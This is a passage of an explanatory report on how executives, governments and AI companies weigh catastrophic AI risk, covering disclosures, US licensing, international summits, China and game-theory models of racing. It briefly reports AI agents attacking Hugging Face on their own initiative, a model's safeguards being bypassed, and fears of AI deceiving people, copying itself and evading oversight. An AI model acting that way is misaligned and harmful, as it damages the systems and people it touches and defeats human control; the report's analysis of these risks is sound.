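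Refusing to use AI wouldn't keep a company safe from it either. Criminals will use AI to attack hospitals and banks whether or not those institutions use it themselves. Walsh calls AI models for cyber defence "an absolute necessity for businesses", because so much of their infrastructure is decades old. He also told Lichtenberg that this was a multi-billion-dollar opportunity for KPMG, so he isn't a neutral judge. But there is independent evidence for the argument. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face had to detect and stop them even though it hadn't deployed them.

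Siegel (2026), in *The backwards AI pacing debate*, makes an economic case for concentrating on adoption. He thinks the argument over how fast to develop AI misses the point, because in past technological revolutions the greatest fortunes went to people who understood that "a frontier is worthless until the settlers have arrived". If he is right, most companies have a great deal to gain from existing models. But a supporter of a pause could use the same argument, because the more valuable today's models are, the less businesses would lose if developers waited a year or two before training better ones.

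The case for adoption is weaker for companies as a group than for any one company. One supermarket's subscription makes no difference to frontier AI development, but spending by thousands of companies helps pay for it, and the prospect of that spending helps developers raise money. Executives can fairly reply that this is a reason for governments to act, since no customer can solve the problem alone. To be consistent, they would then have to support such action, or at least not oppose it, and few have publicly supported or opposed a slowdown.

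Companies are also poor at preparing for distant risks. Quantum computers may one day break the encryption that protects most business data, and US executive orders require a move to safer encryption by 2030 or 2031. In KPMG's survey, 62% of the chief executives said they knew about this danger but didn't yet treat it as a priority, and only 4% had plans in place. Engineers understand this problem and already have replacements for the vulnerable encryption. Companies seem unlikely to prepare better for loss of control, which has no agreed date or remedy.

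Controls may be falling behind even the visible risks. The Conference Board's *AI Is Changing Leadership Faster Than Organizations Are Adapting* (2026) warns that leadership structures, skills and safeguards are struggling to keep up with the speed of AI-assisted work. IBM surveyed 1,667 senior executives responsible for AI between April and June 2026, and 48% said that AI agents act across their workflows, according to EconoTimes' *IBM Survey Finds Few AI Executives Control Investment Decisions* (2026). Three quarters reported that governance, risk or compliance had delayed AI-driven action. These delays might mean that the controls are working, but an executive under pressure to show results could easily see the controls as an obstacle. Finance chiefs worry most about uncertain costs, transparency and managing risk when it comes to governing AI, according to Deloitte's *North American CFOs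 express concerns about AI governance and risk management* (2026).

The most common safeguard is a person who can overrule the AI, but it works only if that person is willing to disagree with it. In 2023 the heads of professional services firms overwhelmingly told Sonnenfeld and Tian that AI could never truly replace human judgment in their fields. *Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves* (Peck, 2026) reports on an August 2026 survey of office workers who use AI, conducted by the research company Charter. Of the 503 executives surveyed, 32.8% said they trusted AI more than their own judgment, compared with 16.3% of employees without management duties. Peck points out that the survey measured what executives say about their trust, not whether they follow AI's advice on important decisions. Still, a bank can't rely on senior approval as a check if a third of its senior people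 trust AI's judgment over their own.

### Investors and bankers who warn of something worse

A few prominent business figures have sounded more like alignment researchers when talking about AI. In May 2025 the hedge fund manager Paul Tudor Jones told CNBC that AI was an imminent threat to humanity's security. He had recently attended a private conference where the organisers asked the guests whether there was a 10% chance that AI would kill half of humanity within 20 years. By his account most of the guests disagreed, but the AI developers on the panel agreed, and so did he. Jones was largely passing on the developers' opinion, but the story suggests that a business audience can hear such a warning directly from the people building AI and remain unconvinced.

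Warren Buffett, then the head of Berkshire Hathaway, compared AI with nuclear weapons at the company's annual meeting in May 2024. He called both a genie that nobody knows how to put back in the bottle. His example was much smaller in scale, a fake video of himself so convincing that he could imagine sending it money. Buffett admits that he doesn't understand AI. His comparison shows how serious he thinks the matter is, but it isn't an estimate of how likely extinction is. Richard Branson, the founder of Virgin, went further by signing the call to prohibit superintelligence.

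Jamie Dimon, who runs the bank JPMorgan Chase, said at Davos in January 2026 that AI might move too fast for society, and that there could be civil unrest if companies suddenly replaced huge numbers of truck drivers. He was prepared to accept government limits on mass layoffs to prevent this. He wants slower use of AI in such cases rather than slower development, and his bank continues to spend heavily on the technology.

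Central bankers have similar concerns, since they are responsible for jobs and financial stability. Lisa Cook, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said in early 2026 that she viewed the general adoption of AI "with caution". She thought workers might lose jobs before companies created new ones, raising unemployment during the transition, CIO Dive reports. Her colleague Michael Barr expected companies that adopt AI to lose productivity at first and gain more later, as manufacturers have with other new technologies. If he is right, executives can't learn much from a disappointing first year about whether their investment will pay off. Neither governor discussed human extinction in the remarks CIO Dive reported.

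Roger McNamee, an early Facebook investor who later became one of its critics, told chief executives at Sonnenfeld's June 2024 event "to pause". He meant that they should stop hurrying to adopt AI, because he doubted that it was ready for serious work. That argument is weaker now that AI has become far more capable. He had said the year before that he feared a few companies would gain the same control over their customers that Google has in search, and that concern has held up much better.

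Some executives expect AI to advance extremely fast and are enthusiastic about it. Dan Schulman, the chief executive of Verizon, predicted in September 2026 that AI would match human abilities across the board within 18 months. He also told an audience at a Ford event that they would see "the collapse of the 21st century in the next five to 10 years". He meant that a century of progress would be squeezed into a decade, not that society would collapse, as the headline of *‘This revolution is happening in years, not decades’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) makes clear.

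### What companies put in their annual reports

Executives have to be more careful about what their companies publish for shareholders than about what they say at conferences, because they are legally accountable for it. American listed companies file a yearly report, Form 10-K, that must describe the main factors that make their shares risky. In 2023, 12% of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, named AI as a material risk. The share rose to 58% in 2024 and 72% in 2025, according to a Conference Board study reported by Fortune (2025). It reached 83% when filings up to December 2025 were included, according to The Conference Board's *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges*.

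Other researchers have found the same trend using different methods. Stanford Law School's *Material by Design* reports that the Autonomy Institute reviewed 503 filings from 2025 and judged that 380 companies had added or expanded warnings about AI. It also cites a Maastricht University study, which found that 43% of companies mentioned AI risks in 2024, seven times the share in 2022. The Conference Board's *AI and the New Cyber Risk Landscape* (2026) shows that disclosure has also grown in Europe since 2023, mainly among financial, industrial, communications and technology companies.

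Companies mostly name commercial harms. Reputation came first in the 2025 study, with 38% of companies warning that a failed project or a faulty customer service tool could damage their brand. Another 20% named cybersecurity, according to BetaNews' *Most big US companies now flag AI use*. Companies described lawsuits as a slower danger, and also mentioned privacy, answers made up by AI, biased decisions and rivals who might use AI better. Loss of control over AI doesn't appear among the leading risks.

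The omission of loss of control from a 10-K does not show that the board has considered it and dismissed it. A 10-K exists to help investors judge a company's shares, and a catastrophe that destroyed every company would be no reason to prefer one share over another. Boards may also lack the knowledge to judge the risk. The Conference Board reports that 51% of S&P 500 companies disclose technology skills among their directors, but fewer than 3% disclose AI expertise.

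The jump from 12% to 83% also doesn't measure how much more frightened companies have become. They use AI far more than they did in 2023, so more can go wrong. The Conference Board also counts robotics and ordinary automation as AI. And lawyers have a reason to add warnings, because a company that has warned of a problem is easier to defend if shareholders sue after it happens. The Pomerantz Monitor's *The Impact of AI on Corporate Risk Reporting* (2026) notes that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates these reports, has no specific rules on disclosing AI. Companies therefore choose much of the wording themselves, and can easily add a short paragraph about AI.

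### Reading silence and alarm

Chief executives have strong reasons to sound confident about AI. In a survey of 640 chief executives by the consultancy BCG, half believed that their job stability depended on getting AI right in 2026, according to the World Economic Forum's *CEOs are all in on AI but anxieties remain* (2026). Companies planned to keep investing even if that year's projects failed. An executive who warned shareholders that AI might cause human extinction would have to justify the company's heavy spending on it.

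Politics also discourages executives from speaking. Axios' *Most CEOs say Trump policy has harmed their businesses, new survey finds* (2025) reports that when Sonnenfeld polled executives anonymously in September 2025, many criticised President Trump's economic policies, but they kept fairly quiet in public for fear of retribution. Trump's administration wanted AI to advance quickly, so an executive who favoured a ban might well have kept that private. Executives' public silence is therefore poor evidence that they are unconcerned, though this doesn't show that many favour a ban.

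People who warn about AI can also have something to gain. A firm that sells cyber defence benefits when its clients are afraid, and an executive who calls AI the biggest change in history makes an expensive investment in it look farsighted. Dimon's remarks about layoffs are a little more persuasive because he was accepting a possible restriction on his own bank.

Insurers' behaviour is easier to interpret, because they give up premiums when they refuse a risk. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some business policies, although AIG said it had no immediate plans to do so. Insurers can cover a large loss at one company with premiums from thousands of others that make no claim, but this is harder if thousands of companies use the same model and it makes the same mistake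 everywhere at once. An insurer could then face all their claims in the same week, even if each company had managed its own risk sensibly, with good records and a person checking the output.

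## Governments: leading the race or agreeing on limits

American and Chinese companies build nearly all frontier AI, so executives who leave the largest dangers to governments are leaving them mainly to those two countries. Officials in both have said that AI could become dangerous and that their own country must not fall behind. President Trump's administration usually treats falling behind as the greater danger. Chinese leaders, the European Union and others argue that states need shared limits because no state can contain the risk alone. Neither side's actions have fully matched its statements.

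### The case for staying ahead

At the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025, Vice President JD Vance made the best-known case for leading the race. He told the other governments that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and that nobody would win the future by "hand-wringing about safety", according to Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025).

Vance compared AI with the steam engine and argued that heavy regulation now would stop innovators from taking the risks needed to develop it. He said that when "a massive incumbent" wants safety regulation, governments should ask whether it would benefit the public or the incumbent. He also said that authoritarian governments had stolen AI and used it for surveillance, propaganda and military intelligence, and that a country that bought their cheap technology would be chaining itself to "an authoritarian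 master". On this view, a democracy that slows down doesn't make the world safer, because a worse government will build the same systems and set the terms for everyone else.

Vance conceded that concerns about safety don't all "go out the window", as quoted in *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (Hodges, 2025). But he spent much more of the speech on the faults of European regulation than on what governments might do about safety.

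Trump took the same line in September 2026, the day after the heads of the leading AI companies called for slower development. At a golf tournament in Ireland, he blamed the warnings on "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen", and said twice that whoever wins with AI wins (ABC News, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). A day or so later he complained of a "sick conspiracy" against AI (CNA, *Trump blasts 'sick conspiracy' against AI as warnings mount*, 2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson was milder. He wanted "some guardrails" so that AI "doesn't run away", but also called losing America's edge over China a national security threat.

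Trump also suggested that winning would itself help with the risks, ABC News reports. He didn't explain how, but there is a serious argument for it. Suppose the United States is two years ahead of China. It can then spend six months testing a doubtful model and still be ahead, whereas a country level with its rival would fall behind. Someone who is very worried about loss of control could want an American lead for this reason. But the argument works only if the leader uses the time for testing, and Trump gave no specifics about the guardrails he had in mind. A lead of a few months would also leave much less time for testing.

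Trump's adviser David Sacks has given a different reason to discount the danger. In August 2025 he wrote on X that the "doomer narratives" had been wrong. In those narratives, one model would improve itself rapidly and leave the rest behind, but he argued that the leading models were clustering at similar levels of ability. That would weaken the argument for racing, because if competitors tend to stay close, nobody wins by much and a country that slips a little behind can catch up. Sacks can avoid this problem because he has often described winning as getting most of the world to use American chips and models, but a country can do that without being the first to build a superintelligence.

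Sacks's colleagues seem less sure that they understand the technology. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, whose title begins "Winning the Race", says that people don't understand the inner workings of frontier systems well. Pope Leo made the same observation ten months later but concluded that development should slow down.

### What Washington did in 2026

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order attributes America's lead partly to its refusal to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation", but it also sets up something that looks much like regulation.

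The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, runs a classified test of how well a model can attack computers. If a model passes a threshold, the NSA's director may designate it a "covered frontier model". The developer can then let the government examine the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom the developer and the government choose together. The arrangement is voluntary, and Trump added a clause stating that nothing in that part of the order authorises mandatory licensing.

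The order's 30 days were a compromise. Officials had wanted up to 90 days in a draft that Trump rejected in May, and some people in the industry had pushed for 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

The order deals with a narrow part of AI risk. The NSA's test covers only cyber capability, so a model that could hide its aims from its makers or help a terrorist design a biological virus wouldn't count as a covered model unless it was also very good at breaking into computers. Trump was also mainly worried about what people might do with AI. He told the attorney general to give priority to prosecuting people who use AI agents to steal data. But when agents attack a company on their own initiative, as OpenAI's did the following month, there is no obvious person to prosecute.

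Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department went much further than the order. It used export control law, which normally governs the sale of weapons and sensitive technology abroad, to stop foreigners from using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The Brennan Center (2026) called the ban "chaotic". Anthropic had to withdraw both models, then restored them on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026).

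Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* attributes the decision to a report from Amazon that someone had bypassed the model's safeguards. Officials had run no formal tests and had no agreed threshold for when a model is too dangerous to release. The administration was already on bad terms with Anthropic, so it is hard to tell whether officials feared the model or wanted to punish the company.

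Officials then pressured OpenAI. On 26 June the company confirmed that it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of government-vetted organisations, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). The paper uses the race argument against the administration, warning that such limits could slow American innovation and hand a victory to Chinese competitors.

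In early August the administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework but declined to publish it. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that the framework is voluntary in name only, and Lawfare also calls it a de facto licensing system. De Mooy (2026) also complains of its secrecy in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*. In November officials were still withholding the details, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

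A normal licensing system has published criteria and lets applicants appeal a refusal. American AI companies have neither protection, but they know that the government can shut down a product after its release. An analysis at Just Security argues that the president couldn't lawfully create mandatory licensing without authority from Congress and that courts would quickly block an attempt. Officials can avoid this obstacle as long as companies cooperate or export control law can be stretched to cover chatbots.

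The administration's actions are better evidence of what it fears than Trump's remarks in Ireland. It accepted a commercial cost, and some risk to the American lead, to keep a powerful hacking tool from people who might misuse it. It has done nothing comparable about the risk of losing control of AI. Nor has it consistently acted as if "whoever wins AI wins". In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue, although the chips are useful for training large models and could help China catch up.

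### What four summits said about catastrophe

Efforts to agree on limits reached their high point in November 2023, when the British government gathered ministers and company heads at Bletchley Park for the first AI Safety Summit. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, had said in a speech a week earlier that humanity could lose control of AI completely in the most unlikely but extreme cases, though he added that people didn't need to lose sleep over it yet.

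The American and Chinese governments both endorsed a declaration at Bletchley that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether intended or not. The signatories also agreed that many of the risks are international by nature and that countries should deal with them together. Governments have held three more summits since then, and the language has changed each time.

| Summit | Who endorsed the text | Who held back | Wording on the gravest harms |
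|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the US and China, and the EU | No government that attended | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers' statement) | 27 countries and the EU | China, which attended | "severe risks", including AI that evades human oversight |
| Paris, February 2025 | More than 60 countries, including China | The US and the UK | None; a general wish for safe and trustworthy AI |
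| New Delhi, February 2026 | 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | No major AI power | None; the word "risk" does not appear |

The ministers at Seoul dropped the word "catastrophic", but they were in some ways more precise than their predecessors. They listed abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as helping non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons, deceiving people, or copying itself without permission. They also wanted to work out thresholds at which such abilities would become intolerable.

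This approach ended with the Paris summit. The French hosts renamed the event an "Action Summit", and the final statement was mostly about access to AI, jobs and the environment. Vance refused to sign it, Deseret News (2025) reported. The Associated Press (2025) described a three-way split in which America took a hands-off approach, Europe tightened its rules and China expanded AI through state-backed companies. Britain also refused to sign, for nearly the opposite reason to Vance's. A government spokesman said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little to address the harder questions of national security.

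A year later in New Delhi, almost everyone signed the summit declaration. *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), published by the Embassy of India, Belgrade, lists the United States, China, Britain, Russia, Iran and Israel among the signatories. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) counted 86 countries and two organisations at first, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* put the total at 91 after more had joined.

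The governments could all agree because the text committed them to so little. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in about two pages. In the passage on security, which comes closest to the concerns of Bletchley, the governments noted only that a deeper understanding of "potential security aspects" remains important, and they gave the leading role to measures that the industry adopts by itself. The American government could sign this without retracting anything Vance had said in Paris.

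Changes in hosts and signatories help explain why catastrophic harm received less attention at later summits, so governments did not necessarily stop believing in it. Each host had its own priorities, and India wanted to help poorer countries get access to AI. Most of the new signatories don't have a frontier developer to restrain, so they care more about whether they will get the benefits. The governments at Bletchley had also commissioned a scientific report on the dangers, led by Yoshua Bengio, and every edition has discussed loss of control. Ministers don't have to sign the report, which protects the science from diplomacy but also means that no minister has to respond to it.

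### The United Nations and the European Union

The summits were invitation-only at first, which annoyed countries that weren't invited. But every state has a vote in the UN General Assembly, which agreed by consensus in August 2025 to create a scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, first in Geneva in July 2026 and then in New York in 2027. The panel's 40 members serve as individuals and summarise the evidence without recommending policies. The panel is clearly modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose reports give negotiators a common set of facts. Neither the panel nor the dialogue may consider military uses of AI, the subject that worries the pope most.

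In June 2023 António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said he would favour an AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sends inspectors to nuclear plants. But he acknowledged that only member states could create one, and they have not done so.

The American government opposes even the weaker version. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. When the General Assembly voted on the panel's members in February 2026, 117 countries were in favour and only the United States and Paraguay were against. The panel may not recommend anything, so it would have little if any control over AI, but American officials may fear that it would be a first step, as scientific assessments were on the climate.

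World leaders spoke on the record about the race to superintelligence at the UN that September. A head of government who has called the race dangerous will find it harder to ignore at home, but the speeches don't commit anyone to a limit. The General Assembly can't bind a state that disagrees, and the state whose agreement matters most had already voted against a panel of scientists.

The European Union has gone furthest in turning concern into law. Ursula von der Leyen, who heads its executive, quoted the one-sentence extinction statement to the European Parliament in September 2023, less than four months after its publication. Under the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, a developer that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁵ operations must assess and reduce any "systemic" risks and report serious incidents. Sanders and Casar later chose the same threshold for their pause,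 but the EU allows developers to build models above it. Developers who sign the EU's code of practice agree to examine four dangers in particular: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation and loss of control.

The EU acted without a treaty, because its rules cover any model sold in Europe, wherever it was built. A foreign developer must therefore comply or lose a market of about 450 million people. In Paris, Vance countered that some small firms had already responded to Europe's privacy law by blocking European users, so strict rules can leave a region without products that are available elsewhere. European officials seem to feel the pressure. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the Act's rules on high-risk uses such as hiring, although it left the duties on frontier models in place.

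### China in its own documents

American politicians often cite China as the reason they can't slow down, but few discuss what Chinese officials have written. Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. He proposed that AI should always remain under human control and that developers should build systems others can review, monitor and trace. In the same document, China opposed exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development, a clear reference to American limits on chip exports.

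Chinese officials have described the risk of losing control of AI more bluntly than most Western governments have. In September 2024 a national standards committee published an AI safety framework warning that future systems might acquire resources on their own, copy themselves, seek power and try to take control from humans. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang said at Davos in January 2025 that countries can't step on the accelerator with confidence if the brakes don't work. Three months later Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's leadership that AI brought unprecedented opportunities and risks.

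In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably based in Shanghai. He warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies. The proposal appeals to poorer countries, which fear being left out, and would give China its own institution to rival those America dominates.

It is unclear how much of this is sincere. Beijing gains from asking for shared rules while it is behind, since any agreed limit would slow the leader most. "Human control" can also mean control by the Party, whose regulators already require chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". But Beijing has also warned its own officials, in Chinese, about machines that seek power, which it would have no need to do if it wanted only propaganda. The Party also has reason to dislike a machine that nobody can command, because it tolerates no rival for power.

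It is also unclear whether China is in the race Trump describes. In August 2025 its government set targets for spreading AI through the economy, including a usage rate above 70% for new AI devices and agents by 2027, but it set no date for superintelligence. If Chinese leaders mostly want AI in factories and clinics, American developers may be racing mainly against one another. However, Chinese companies do train frontier models, and their government could change its priorities long before US officials noticed.

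On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. The draft would cover a company that deploys a restricted model overseas, but not foreigners who use one through a website or an app, according to *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, October 2026). Technology already open to the public would be exempt. One of the ministry's stated aims was to prevent misuse. Washington had used the same kind of law against Anthropic in June, but China's proposal was milder and came with advance notice. Both governments are trying to control who gets the technology, which is compatible with making it more powerful as quickly as possible.

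### Washington and Beijing in the autumn of 2026

It was surprising that Trump and Xi discussed AI limits at all, given what Trump had said in Ireland. Just before Xi's state visit to Washington in late September, American and Chinese negotiators held talks on the subject, which China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called candid and constructive. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that at the end of the visit both governments announced a channel for dealing with AI-related incidents.

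They also agreed to start a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The White House said that the two leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", so the term here means roughly AI in general. The name doesn't imply that the two governments are negotiating the ban that Sanders, Hinton and Bannon want.

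Xi and Trump still sounded very different. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reports that Xi called for AI to stay "under human control", while Trump said he would leave regulation "exactly where it is" and relied on the Justice Department as the main guardrail. China's government afterwards called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI (*China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, The Express Tribune, 2026).

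Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, then became the main American spokesman for cooperation with China. At a dinner in New York in November, he said the two countries would go on competing but had to reduce the risks and avoid misunderstandings. He wanted them to share methods for testing models and to set up a direct line for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). At the same dinner, China's ambassador, Xie Feng, asked both sides to put cooperation first, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026).

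Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had talked about superintelligence with great interest but hadn't discussed its definition. Just before the meeting, his administration had tightened limits on exports of advanced chips to China.

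The clearest result was about weapons. Bessent said the next day that both leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi had agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. If Bessent described it correctly, the new understanding covers far more than nuclear weapons, and it resembles what Pope Leo and the World Council of Churches have asked for. It is also vaguer, so even an officer's hurried approval of targets chosen by a machine might satisfy it.

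Governments can want an incident channel without trusting each other much. If AI agents escaped from an American company's test and broke into a Chinese bank, the attack might look like an act of the American government, and officials in both countries would want to clear that up quickly. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 for a similar reason, after the Cuban missile crisis, and they kept building nuclear weapons for another quarter of a century. Analysts quoted in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) made much the same point about AI, which they see as a shared risk overshadowed by competition. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, judged that serious cooperation was unlikely until a major incident occurred.

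### Can one country slow down while another races?

The two views conflict most directly over this question, and simple game theory helps show why intelligent people answer it differently. In this example, two countries, A and B, each choose to slow down or to race. The scores below are invented, with A's listed first, and higher is better.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
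| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If country B slows, country A gets 3 by slowing too and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by slowing and 1 by racing. So A does better by racing whatever B does, and B can reason the same way. They both race and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had slowed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to slow doesn't help, because each country would gain by breaking it. This is the defection argument at its strongest, and it is roughly the situation that Vance and Trump describe.

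The table leaves out the possibility that racing causes a catastrophe for both countries. Suppose each country would lose 20 points in an AI catastrophe, five times what it could gain by winning. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is zero if both countries slow down, 10% if one races and 12% if both do. The second racer adds only two percentage points because one uncontrollable system is enough to harm both countries. Each country's expected loss is then 2 points when one country races (10% of 20) and 2.4 points when both do. Subtracting these losses from the payoffs in the first table gives a different game.

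| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | −2, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, −2 | −1.4, −1.4 |

Now A's best choice depends on B. If B slows, A prefers to slow too, because 3 is more than 2. If B races, A still prefers to race, because −1.4 is better than −2. Neither country wants to break an agreement that the other is keeping, but each fears being the only one to keep it. Game theorists call this a stag hunt or an assurance game.

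Slowing down can be A's better choice even if A isn't certain that B will slow down too. Let *p* be the chance that B slows. Slowing then gives A an average of 3*p* − 2(1 − *p*) points, and racing gives it 2*p* − 1.4(1 − *p*). The two are equal when *p* is 0.375, so A should slow down if it thinks *p* is higher than that. Inspectors can therefore miss some violations in such a game and still be useful, as long as they make each side confident enough that the other is keeping its word.

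But the result depends on how great the danger is. If the chance of catastrophe is 6% when one country races and 8% when both do, A needs to be 75% sure that B will slow before it slows too. If the chance is below 5% with a single racer, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma again. If the danger is much greater, or the loss counts for much more than 20 points, slowing can be the better choice even when B races, because the added risk to A from racing then outweighs the gain in position. Alex Sobel's claim that superintelligence would endanger the country that built it belongs to this last case.

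Much of the dispute about China is a dispute about how likely catastrophe is. When Trump says that critics are "bringing up things that won't happen", he is putting the chance near zero, and his conclusion largely follows from that assumption. Someone who puts it at 10% can look at the same rival, with the same intentions, and reasonably want an agreement.

An agreement to limit AI would still need verification that works, and arms control offers a bad precedent as well as good ones. The Soviet Union ratified the Biological Weapons Convention in 1975 and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. The treaty had no inspectors, and small laboratories are easy to hide. Large AI training runs are harder to hide, but a register of computing power like the one ControlAI proposes wouldn't be enough to check them.

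Speed may be a greater difficulty. In a prisoner's dilemma repeated over years, cheating is usually a bad idea if the other side soon finds out. A country that races secretly for a year gets 4 points instead of 3, but if its rival then starts racing too, it gets 1 instead of 3 every year after that. This assumes that the rival can catch up. If a year's head start gave one country a permanent advantage, for instance because its AI was improving itself, that country would keep getting 4. People who fear rapid self-improvement therefore have the best reason to want an agreement, but also to doubt that it would hold.

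More openness can also increase the danger. In a 2016 paper, "Racing to the precipice", Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled several teams that could each finish sooner by skimping on safety. They found that the danger rose as the teams learned more about one another's progress, because a team that knows it is slightly behind is tempted to take more risk to catch up. Bessent's plan to share testing methods therefore looks sensible, because it would help both countries recognise a dangerous model without revealing either one's progress.

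The tables also oversimplify the choice. A government can slow down in small ways without anyone's permission. The United States kept two of its best models off the market for 19 days in June 2026, and nobody has shown that China gained from it. Anthropic's researchers could keep working during the delay, so it is weak evidence about a halt in development. It does suggest that a country with some margin can spend a few weeks testing each model before release without losing its lead, even if its rival does no testing. The defection argument starts to matter for a pause of a year or more. The two governments would need inspectors for a pause that long, and they have not agreed to any so far.

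## What AI companies say, and whether their warnings serve them

AI companies have now asked for a limit on frontier AI that they would have to obey. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on the industry to slow down. Within nine hours the four biggest AI developers had endorsed a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). The companies ask for less than many outsiders do, although some of them describe a larger and nearer danger. Critics on the right and the left suspect that the warnings are good for business.

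### Amodei's change of mind

Amodei came to this position in stages. In January 2026, according to Puel's *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)* (2026), he called AI an existential risk but thought that slowing it down was basically impossible, because autocracies would press on while democracies held back. In June, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), he wanted frontier models to go through rigorous tests, as cars, aeroplanes and drugs do, and wanted the government to block or reverse the release of any that failed. A rule about releases would still have let developers build what they liked in private. By September he also wanted them to improve their models more slowly.

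Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons. The first is that since about the summer, AI has been helping to build its successors so effectively that progress could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. The second is the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face. It did little damage, but he thinks a more capable swarm with the same aims could have been catastrophic. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Few popes or government ministers have given a warning this specific.

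Amodei also explains why he didn't support a pause in 2023. The models of that time could barely act on their own or deceive anyone, so he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from, and he thinks an extra year or two of such research could greatly reduce the risk. People who signed the 2023 letter can fairly reply that governments could have used the time too, because writing laws and training inspectors takes years and doesn't require a capable model to study. Amodei himself describes politicians as slow in his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, comparing them to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello.

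His September plan had three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and democratic governments would then try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Puel notes that no AI company had taken such measures alone before, but calls them modest.

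On 30 November Amodei turned the plan into an outline for a federal law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, "speed limits" on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they started training a new frontier model or using one internally, according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Amodei also suggested that the government should be able to block training as well as releases, and that developers should wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next.

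If AI became so good at AI research that a finished model could design and train its successor instantly, a 90-day wait would still limit a company to about four generations of models a year, and a 60-day wait to about six. Developers now take months over each model, so the rule would slow them less today than in a runaway acceleration, when people would need it most. But during the wait a company could keep doing research with its previous model, which may be nearly as good.

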